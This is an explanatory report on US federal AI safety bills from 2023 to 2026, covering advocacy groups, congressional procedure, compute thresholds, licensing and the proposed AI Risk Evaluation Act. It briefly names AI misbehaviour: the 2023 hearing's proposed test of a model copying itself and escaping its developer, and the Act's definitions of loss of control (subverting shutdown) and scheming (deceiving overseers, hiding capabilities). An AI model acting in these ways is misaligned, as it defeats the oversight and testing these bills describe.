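# Federal frontier AI bills backed by safety groups, and what became of them

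## Safety groups and the steps a bill must pass in Congress

Between 2023 and 2025, advocacy organizations that worry about severe harm from advanced AI drafted, endorsed or lobbied for a series of bills in the United States Congress. Some would have required developers to get a government license for their most powerful models. Others would have set up government testing, protected employees who report dangers, made exporters keep track of AI chips, or changed who pays when an AI system causes harm. By December 6, 2026, none of them had become law as a stand-alone statute, but the groups did get some smaller provisions into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill.

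A safety group is an advocacy organization whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, rather than issues such as copyright or biased hiring software. Many of the bills these groups backed cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, because a developer has to know whether the law applies to it. Drafters therefore usually set a numerical threshold, based on either the developer's spending or the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

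Several bills set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no developer would cross by accident. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips, running at full speed, would need 116 days.

The argument for counting operations is that more computing power, applied to more data, tends to produce a better model. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Policy, Kraus wrote that researchers trained one of the best models of 2012 on two chips, while the top models of 2025 needed tens of thousands. Kraus also noted that engineers use computing power to discover more efficient ways of training. As methods improve, however, developers can build increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed threshold.

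### The groups

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The fund argues mostly on grounds of national security and American leadership. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include a registry of cutting-edge chips, hardware that stops working in unauthorized countries, and protection for whistleblowers.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, earlier called Encode Justice, in July 2020 while still in high school. Two of its lawyers previously worked at the Action Fund. Encode works in the states as well as in Washington, and counts AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among its wins.

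Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works on emerging technology in general and organizes many of the coalition letters sent to Congress. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma.

The Center for AI Policy was unusually open about wanting binding rules for every American AI developer. Volunteers launched it in June 2023. It never had more than ten full-time employees, and it closed in mid-2025 when it ran out of money.

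The Future of Life Institute is older and better known, largely for a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It also funds other groups, including Encode.

Two more organizations want to go much further than most of these bills would. ControlAI, which began in Britain, lobbies legislators to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, spent about two decades on the theory of making such systems safe. Its governance team now works on international agreements to halt their development.

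### Drafting, endorsing and lobbying

A group described as "behind" a bill may have supplied its text, publicly endorsed it, or talked to congressional offices about it. The evidence for each is different, and some of it is poor.

A group's role in drafting is the hardest to establish. Only members of Congress can introduce bills, and nonpartisan attorneys in each chamber turn their proposals into legislative language. An outside group's text can therefore advance only if a congressional office adopts it. The best public evidence of a group's drafting is a model bill published under its own name. For example, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would have required permits based on private audits, and the Center invited congressional offices to borrow all or part of it.

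Line edits to somebody else's bill are much harder to trace. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, wrote in 2025 that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their bills. Green-Lowe gave examples of such changes, including more power for a safety office and financial independence for its officials, but would not name the congressional offices, saying that would be a serious breach of Washington norms. That may well be true, but without the names, outsiders cannot check the claim about the edits, which came in an appeal for donations.

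Encode calls a section of the fiscal year 2025 NDAA on human control of nuclear launch decisions "our provision". It also says it "formally sponsored" SB 53, California's AI safety law. In California's legislature, an outside organization that champions a bill can be its official sponsor, whereas in Congress the sponsor is always the member who introduces it.

Endorsements are much easier to find, since lawmakers and the groups both want people to see them. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), which announced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, lists six endorsing organizations, including the Center for AI Policy, Encode and ARI, and quotes their leaders. Coalition letters also publicize support. ARI announced one for the same bill, with more than 20 signers, in MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses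 AI Whistleblower Bill*.

Endorsements matter because most offices want to support bills that can pass, Green-Lowe explained, so staffers keep asking what other groups think of a proposal. Green-Lowe was exasperated that the Center was the only organization listed as an endorser of a 2024 bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a fairly uncontroversial measure costing $5 million. On this view, when other groups stay silent, members conclude that experts do not care and that they can use their political capital elsewhere.

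Endorsing a bill does not prove that a group wrote it. In October 2024, a coalition led by ITI, a trade association for technology companies, and ARI asked congressional leaders to write the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, into law (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signers pointed to two bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Committees in both chambers had approved the bills before the letter was signed. The 66 signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Center for AI Policy, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Palantir, Lockheed Martin and the National Retail Federation. Signing the letter is no more evidence that the safety groups wrote the bills than that the retailers did.

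A missing signature also does not show opposition. The Future of Life Institute did not sign that letter, but it signed another that ARI and ITI headed.

Lobbying means contacting members of Congress, their staff or executive officials to influence a decision, and federal law requires organizations that do enough of it to register and report. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for instance, has a register entry dating from September 11, 2023. Under the U.S. Code, each quarterly report must list the specific issues lobbied on, with bill numbers as far as practicable. The House of Representatives also instructs filers to describe the sections of a bill that interest them.

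In practice, the reports are often less informative than that. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists seven measures by number and title, including the NDAA and the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported AI chips. It does not include the Alliance's position on any of them, because the form has no line for support or opposition.

Some lists are also out of date. A *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on July 16, covers work for the American Security Fund, which the U.S. Senate register describes as a nonprofit advocating for AI safety and biosecurity. It lists the Chip Security Act and two other current bills, along with some twenty measures from the previous Congress, which had ended six months before. The older measures were presumably copied from an earlier report. A lobbying report is decent evidence that a group was active on AI in Congress, but rather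 weak evidence of what it did about any particular bill.

A group can also campaign for a bill well before formally endorsing it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund published *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, in September 2025. The group did not formally endorse the bill until March 2, 2026, according to its own list of publications.

### From introduction to signature

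A bill begins when a member introduces it and the clerks give it a number, which starts with "H.R." in the House and "S." in the Senate. Often a member of the other chamber introduces a matching companion bill so both chambers can work on it at once. Coons and Grassley's House partners on their whistleblower bill were Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu.

The bill is then referred to committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the Speaker of the House sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while the Senate almost always sends it only to the committee that handles its main subject.

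Most bills stop in committee, usually without a vote. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing or a markup. A markup is a meeting at which committee members propose and vote on amendments, then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, so a chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda, without having to argue against it or assemble a majority to defeat it.

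Both chambers have ways to bypass a committee chair. A majority of the House can sign a petition to pull a bill out of committee, and the Senate can place a bill directly on its calendar without referring it to one. Both routes are uncommon, and neither is likely to work for a bill with modest support.

It is also hard to know afterwards why a chair did not act on a bill, because chairs don't have to give a reason. The chair may have opposed the bill, lacked time, or found too few votes. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so a markup is a real sign of support, but observers can infer very little from its absence about why a bill failed.

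If a majority of the committee votes in favor, the committee "orders the bill reported". The bill goes on the chamber's calendar when the committee formally files its report, which may be some time later. The calendar lists bills eligible for the floor, and many of them never get there.

In the House, majority party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most of those bills come up under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority. For a more contested bill, the leaders can have the Rules Committee write special terms of debate, and the bill then needs only a simple majority.

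Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. The quickest route is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the Senate to take up or pass the bill, and it does so without a recorded vote unless even one senator objects. A senator can also object in advance by privately telling the leadership, which is called placing a hold.

The alternative is cloture, the procedure for ending debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree (usually 60 senators), up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote. The Senate may have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and again to finish it. A majority leader will spend that time on a budget or a major nomination, but a minor technology bill can realistically pass only by unanimous consent, so a single determined opponent can block it.

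Then the other chamber must pass the same text. It can pass the first chamber's bill unchanged or send back an amended version. The two chambers can then trade versions until they agree, or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise. Bills also stall at this stage. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on August 3, shows the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passing the Senate in January 2026 and going no further.

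Finally, the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so sponsors generally need to address the president's objections well before then. The only law under "enacted legislation" in Steptoe's tracker is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent. Nearly all the other bills on the tracker's opening pages were still listed as "Introduced".

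### The 118th and 119th Congresses

All of these steps must happen within a single two-year Congress. The 118th Congress ran from January 3, 2023, to January 3, 2025, and the 119th runs from then until January 3, 2027. When a Congress ends, every unfinished bill dies, even if it has cleared a committee or passed one chamber. To try again, a member must reintroduce the text under a new number and take it back through committee.

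The two bills in the October 2024 letter expired at the end of the 118th Congress. ITI and ARI had asked for a final law before then, when about ten weeks remained, but the House and Senate never agreed on one.

Bill numbers start over with each new Congress, so identifying a bill by number requires knowing which Congress it belongs to. For example, S. 2714 was the CREATE AI Act, a bill to widen researchers' access to computing power, in the 118th Congress, but is a bill about age checks for chatbots in the 119th. On December 6, 2026, the 119th Congress had four weeks left.

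## Licensing proposals, 2023 and 2024

Licensing is the strictest instrument that safety groups backed in Congress. It forbids an activity until an authority has approved it on the merits. People also use the word loosely for weaker rules. Registration only requires a company to tell the government who it is and what it is building. Disclosure requires it to hand over information, such as test results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes a disclosure scheme in which developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Compulsory testing without a pass mark requires a developer to test its model but does not block the release, whatever the result.

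Under a licensing rule, a model stays off the market if the official in charge never reviews the application. The weaker rules let the developer release the model immediately after submitting the paperwork, even if no official reviews it.

### The hearing of May 2023

At a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology on May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to license companies like his own. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman proposed "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above some threshold of capability.

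Senator John Kennedy pressed each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses. He also wanted tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent auditors would confirm the results.

The senators and witnesses cited different precedents. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred the Food and Drug Administration's approach to new medicines. Under his proposal, a developer would have to make a "safety case" explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it. Marcus also wanted an agency that could recall a product after release.

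IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk is greatest, rather than the underlying technology. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she said she didn't think so, though she allowed that some tools might need a license. Senator Mazie Hirono thought it would be hard to sort tools by use, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

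Hirono also had trouble picturing a workable licensing scheme. Altman conceded that the models of 2023 did not need one, but he wanted it for what might come later, on the way to artificial general intelligence. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said training compute would be the easiest measure, but he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents. The next group of senators to draft a bill chose compute. Their choice is understandable, since a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts but has to test a model to learn what it can do.

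### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their own plan in a short outline on September 8, 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The outline from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and companies developing models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was already on sale, so the plan would have applied to products that people were using. These companies would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under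 strong conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing it.

All these conditions concern how the company runs itself. A developer could maintain every program and still produce a model that helps people make weapons. The outline left open whether the oversight body could then refuse a license.

The outline also called for letting victims sue AI companies and for Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI. Export controls and sanctions would limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would keep a public database that included serious incidents. People would have a right to human review of AI decisions about them, and strict limits would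 apply to generative AI involving children.

The Center for AI Policy liked the plan. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the plan "a strong and positive step". It then suggests additions, some of which would have filled the gap about dangerous models. The licensing body would look at each model's competence in areas such as malware, bioweapon design and strategic deception. Its thresholds would adjust as training methods became more efficient. A fast-track exemption would clear systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection software.

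Blumenthal did not meet his timetable. When other senators introduced a bill in December 2024, the Center called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill on mandatory testing.

### The Romney group's framework

The other senators were Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans; Jack Reed, a Democrat; and Angus King, an independent. The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published their framework as a letter dated April 16, 2024 to the four senators leading the chamber's work on AI.

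The framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King was much narrower than the Blumenthal-Hawley plan. It addressed only the risk that AI might help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only if they were general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The sponsors described these models as "still yet to be developed" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Senator Jack Reed's office.

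Within that narrow field, the framework would require a developer to notify the government before starting a training run, build in safeguards, protect the model from theft, and obtain a license before release. Licenses would come in tiers. Developers could release a low-risk model as open source, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or have limited public use. The senators did not settle who would decide on licenses, but they listed the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, and an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for national security risks.

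The senators asked for comments by May 17, 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) praised the framework but found it too narrow. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argues that Congress should also address autonomous systems that people struggle to control, because these could be catastrophic even when their users mean well. The senators did not take this advice, and their bill would have barred the reviewing office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

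### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The senators, now joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the bill as S. 5616 on December 19, 2024. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds that the model must be "accessible to users in the United States". The Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years.

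The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience, and authorized $50 million for it. Developers would have had to follow the office's standards for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws) and separate cybersecurity standards to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bill would also have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers, and owners to report any data center capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a data center would reach the 10^26 threshold in under 12 days.

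Before release, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results with a written notice. The Under Secretary could then open a review, which had to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. Deployment could be prohibited only if the model was found to pose "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer would get an explanation and could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit.

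Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. Other violations of the act could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

These penalties were harsh, but the bill's approval process was weaker than the framework's. If the Under Secretary did nothing, the developer could go ahead. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls this a "presumption of approval". Strictly speaking, the bill created a government veto, not a license. It also dropped the framework's tiers and the duty to give notice before training.

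The bill did not explicitly require developers to wait for a review to finish before deploying a model. It banned deploying a model that the Under Secretary had already prohibited, but the ban did not cover a model still under review. Regulations might have added this requirement, since the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines for developers' duties.

At least two safety groups supported the bill. The Center for AI Policy "strongly" endorses it on its *Bill Endorsements* page, and MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* quotes ARI's Brad Carson calling it "a major step forward". The article also presents the bill as a safeguard against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. This description is generous, because under the bill's text misalignment would matter only if it contributed to one of the five listed risks.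 Hassan's press release, unlike the one for the whistleblower bill, names no endorsers.

The bill was introduced 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, and it expired with that Congress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and the tracker in AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* records no action after its introduction. Romney left the Senate when the Congress ended, and the Center for AI Policy thought that his retirement had overshadowed the bill. The group's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), published the day after the bill's introduction, admitted that it had come too late to pass. The sponsors probably knew this too. Romney said he hoped the bill would be a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration.

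In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). That September, Senate negotiators were reviving the idea of a veto in a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

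### The argument for licensing

The argument for licensing has three premises: some harms from AI cannot be undone, developers would not bear the full cost of those harms, and tests before release can detect the danger. If all three are true, punishing a company after a disaster is a poor substitute for stopping the release, and the company should not decide alone whether to release.

The irreversible harm the Romney group had in mind was mass death. Their letter quotes Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who testified that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could secretly develop a novel chemical, biological or cyber threat. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because anyone can copy them and no court order will recover every copy.

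In 2023 and 2024, the evidence that AI would give attackers this much help was still thin. *Frontier AI Regulation*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, calls the probability that the next generation of models would have such dangerous capabilities "ambiguous", though high enough to justify targeted regulation. The letter from Senator Jack Reed and other senators concedes that a dedicated person could already find much of the relevant information online. The senators worried that AI would gather it in one place for people without expertise.

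The bill dealt with this objection by measuring risk against what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. A model that only repeated textbook material would pass. But this baseline excludes all covered models, including any that the public can already use. The tenth model to offer the same dangerous help would therefore be rated as risky as the first, even though blocking it would achieve much less.

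Open-weight models are a further problem for licensing. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that regulation should not slow down open-source work. A high compute threshold exempts most of that work, and under the framework's tiers a developer could still publish a low-risk model. Neither the threshold nor the tiers address weights that a foreign company puts online. Durbin pointed out at the hearing that an American agency would have no say over what came from abroad. The best reply is that know-your-customer rules for chips and cloud computing could make it harder for foreign developers to train such models, but those rules belong to export policy, and licensing adds little to them.

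The premise about costs is the easiest to defend. If a company worth $100 billion takes a risk that could do $1 trillion of damage, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it will tend to take more risk than the public would accept. Liability law improves a company's incentives, but courts cannot collect money the company does not have.

A licensing office would not necessarily have better incentives. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules that look strict mainly keep out small competitors who cannot afford to comply. The compute threshold reasonably addresses that concern for now. If a chip costs $2 an hour and continuously performs 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million. Few small startups spend that much on one training run, though more will train at that scale as chips get cheaper.

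The conduct of the large companies also fits poorly with the capture theory. Altman and Microsoft's Smith both spoke up for regulation in 2023, but by May 2025 they were urging the Senate to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. If licensing would benefit large companies, they had reason to keep supporting regulation. However, their earlier support carried little risk while no bill was close to passing.

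An office can also fail because its staff know less than the companies it oversees. Blumenthal told the witnesses that without resources and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around" any new agency. The Romney bill would let the office hire at most 50 staff outside ordinary civil service rules, although the Center for AI Policy said the bill would provide a team of 50 technical experts.

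The premise about testing is the weakest. Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee that if a test question was already in a model's training data, a correct answer is little evidence of how the model will handle something new, and that outsiders mostly don't know what is in the data. The Center for AI Policy argued for oversight on the grounds that leading companies struggle to predict when new skills will emerge. That difficulty is also a reason to doubt that an official could find every dangerous skill in 90 days, especially when the developer runs the test.

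A supporter of licensing can reply that uncertainty should count against release. The Future of Life Institute took roughly this position, wanting developers to have to prove that an advanced system is suitable for release. Under that rule, a poor test does less damage because an unclear result means no license. The Romney bill put the burden on the government instead. To block a model, the Under Secretary had to find that its risks were insufficiently mitigated, so an unclear result would normally have led to approval. This business-friendly presumption of approval made the bill depend heavily on good tests, which were scarce at the time.

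Finally, delay is a drawback, partly because China or another rival could get ahead, which Altman named as a danger of regulation. The Center for AI Policy claimed that the bill offered a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". That seems too optimistic, because the 90 days would start only after the developer had finished the office's evaluation, and a company that lost its first review, its second review and its appeal could spend about nine months on them. But OpenAI said it had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, though no law required this. One more 90-day review would be inconvenient for a company that careful, but not disastrous.

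### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

A company could train a model using more than 10^26 operations, find that it can plan a biological attack, and decide never to release it, while its own engineers use it every day.

The Romney bill would not have triggered a review if a company used a model only internally. The bill defined "deploy" as releasing a model, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company using its own model internally would therefore not have had to run the evaluation or notify anyone, and the Under Secretary would have had nothing to prohibit.

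The red-teaming and cybersecurity standards might still have applied, which matters because somebody could steal the model. But they covered only models accessible to "users in the United States", and the bill did not define users. The standards would have applied if the company's engineers counted as users; otherwise the model would have fallen outside the bill altogether. The drafters probably wanted to cover it, since their definition of a developer included anyone who takes steps to start a training run, but a court would have had to decide.

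The April 2024 framework would have done a little better. The government would have known about the model, because developers had to give notice before training, and they had to build in safeguards during development. But the framework required a license only for release. The Blumenthal-Hawley outline might have gone further, since it licensed companies. The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework* (2023) describes it as covering both training and deployment. But the testing it required was "pre-deployment", and the model in this case is never deployed.

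A rule that applies only at release could make matters worse. It raises the cost of releasing a powerful model but not of using it privately, so a company with a borderline model has a reason to keep it in-house. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it to the world all at once "would not go well".

One fix is to license development itself, as Altman's opening statement had suggested. Advocates circulated stricter proposals that would do this, among them the Center for AI Policy's model bill. ControlAI proposed a regulator that would license developers in three tiers and check for risks before, during and after development. The drawback is that officials would have to judge a model before anyone could test it, based on little more than its planned size and the developer's precautions.

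A less demanding remedy is to keep the gate at release and also require developers to report incidents, whether or not they have released the model involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends this, after a case of unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The letter calls pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient". With incident reporting, the government would learn about a dangerous internal model after an accident or near miss.

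## Mandatory federal testing: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, two years after publishing their licensing outline, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing program before releasing them, but the models would not have to pass.

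Senator Josh Hawley's stated aim for the testing was to leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to a press release from his office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), gives the program a similar purpose, supplying Congress with test results on which to base later rules.

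### Duties, penalties and deadlines

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Romney bill. The system's developer would have to participate in the testing program and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the materials needed to run the program. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software through which people use it, and details of its design and training.

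Nobody could deploy a covered model in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting both duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The Romney bill capped fines at $1 million a day.

The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. It would run standardized and classified tests, including attacks at least as good as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) it expects in the real world. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent third-party assessments. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks found.

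Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, then update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. If the department used its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have only 270 days of testing to draw on for the first plan. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

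The bill sets no separate start date for developers' duties, so they would apply from the day of enactment, up to three months before there was a program to join. Under a literal reading, no company could lawfully release a covered model during that time. A court would probably not fine a company for failing to join a program that did not exist, and adding one sentence to the bill would fix the problem.

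### What the tests would look for

The program would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, this could be a loss-of-control scenario, a risk of weaponization by an adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, scheming behavior, or an erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. The term also covers attempts to bring about such an incident.

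The Act defines "loss of control" more broadly than the term suggests. The definition has seven alternatives, and only the last mentions harm to humanity. Others include pursuing goals the system's designers did not intend and subverting a shutdown mechanism. A system also qualifies if it merely "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators." If a shop tells its chatbot never to offer refunds and a customer talks it into offering one, that would be a loss-of-control scenario.

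"Scheming" means behavior by an AI system that is meant to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities. This definition is narrower, and it is more useful to a tester because a model that deliberately does badly on a test can make all the other results misleading.

"Artificial superintelligence" has the strictest definition. To qualify, an AI must be able to operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. It must have all of these characteristics or be easy to modify so that it does.

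These definitions would cause far more trouble if they triggered penalties, but they only determine what the department studies and tells Congress. A company would owe nothing extra because its chatbot gave away a refund, or because officials judged its model close to superintelligence. A broad definition would therefore mainly waste effort. This problem is probably worst for labor markets, because a model's effect on jobs depends on how thousands of employers use it, which a laboratory test can show very little about.

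### Which models cross the threshold

The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the small chunks of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the calculation is

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26,

so the bill would cover it. With 10 trillion tokens, the same model would take 6 × 10^25 operations and fall outside. The line for a model of this size is at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

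Many large models, however, use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only those. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters per token would take about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute could increase more than sixteenfold before the bill applied.

The formula also leaves out most of what happens after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and developers adjust it according to how good the answers are. The operations used for this should count, since the bill refers to all the computing power used to train the system. The bill does not explain how to treat failed runs or a separate model that writes training data, which matters to developers near the threshold.

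Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* raises the familiar problem that better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition in response, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which takes the same steps as a bill. Agency rules ordinarily don't need this approval, and Congress has to act only if it wants to stop them.

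This is probably because the definition determines who faces fines of $1 million a day. A Secretary who could change it alone might lower the threshold to 10^24 and bring in many smaller companies, or raise it to 10^28 and exempt everyone. Keeping that choice in Congress is reasonable, but it makes the threshold very hard to update. The bill provides no fast procedure for the resolution, so a new threshold could stall in committee or face holds like any other bill.

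### Testing without a pass mark

Several news reports described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not be deployed until it met "required safety criteria", and that the fines were for operating without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update referred to "pre-market approvals".

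The bill would let developers deploy a system once they fulfill their duties to participate in the program and provide materials. It contains no safety criteria and no approval step. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* correctly reported that developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements.

A company that had participated in the program and answered every request could release a model without violating S. 2938, even if the department had just reported that the model gives novices working instructions for a nerve agent. Under the Romney bill, an official could have prohibited the release.

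An unfavorable test report might still have some effect. The company could no longer claim ignorance if a victim sued, and the department could warn other agencies. Congress would see the findings in the yearly plan, though by then the model might have been on sale for months. Much of the testing would be classified, so the results would be hard to use in court and hard for customers to learn about.

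The bill does not clearly require testing to be finished before release. The program must "offer" testing, but the bill never defines what it means to participate. It could be read to require that a company complete the tests before release, or only that it enroll and provide what the department requests.

The same vagueness could hurt developers. Reason reported that Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill contains no formal veto, but it sets no deadline for completing a test, so a hostile Secretary could hold up a model by repeatedly asking for more materials. The only limit on these requests is that the materials must be necessary to carry out the program. The Romney bill had harsher penalties but gave officials 90 days for each review.

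### Open weights, fine-tuning and internal use

A company would have to participate in the testing program before publishing its model's weights, because the bill defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system. The fine is charged per day, but it is unclear how many days the violation would last if a company published without participating, since taking the file down would not recover the copies. A court would have to decide whether the company owed $1 million for one day of publishing or would be fined for as long as people could download the weights.

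It is less clear whether the bill covers American companies that host somebody else's open weights. The bill bans deployment by any "person", but defines deployment as something a covered developer does. Covered developers are those who design, code, produce, own or substantially modify the system. A cloud provider that offered an unmodified Chinese model could argue that it did none of these. The bill would cover the Chinese developer if its model was big enough, but the fine would be hard to collect.

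Whether the bill covers fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a bit more for a particular purpose, depends on the words "substantially modifies". For example, a medical startup might take an open-weight model above the threshold and spend 10^22 operations teaching it to write clinical notes. The startup would add only a ten-thousandth of the threshold amount, but the resulting system would still have been trained with more than 10^26 operations in total. If the change is substantial, the startup must join the program and faces the same minimum fine as the largest companies.

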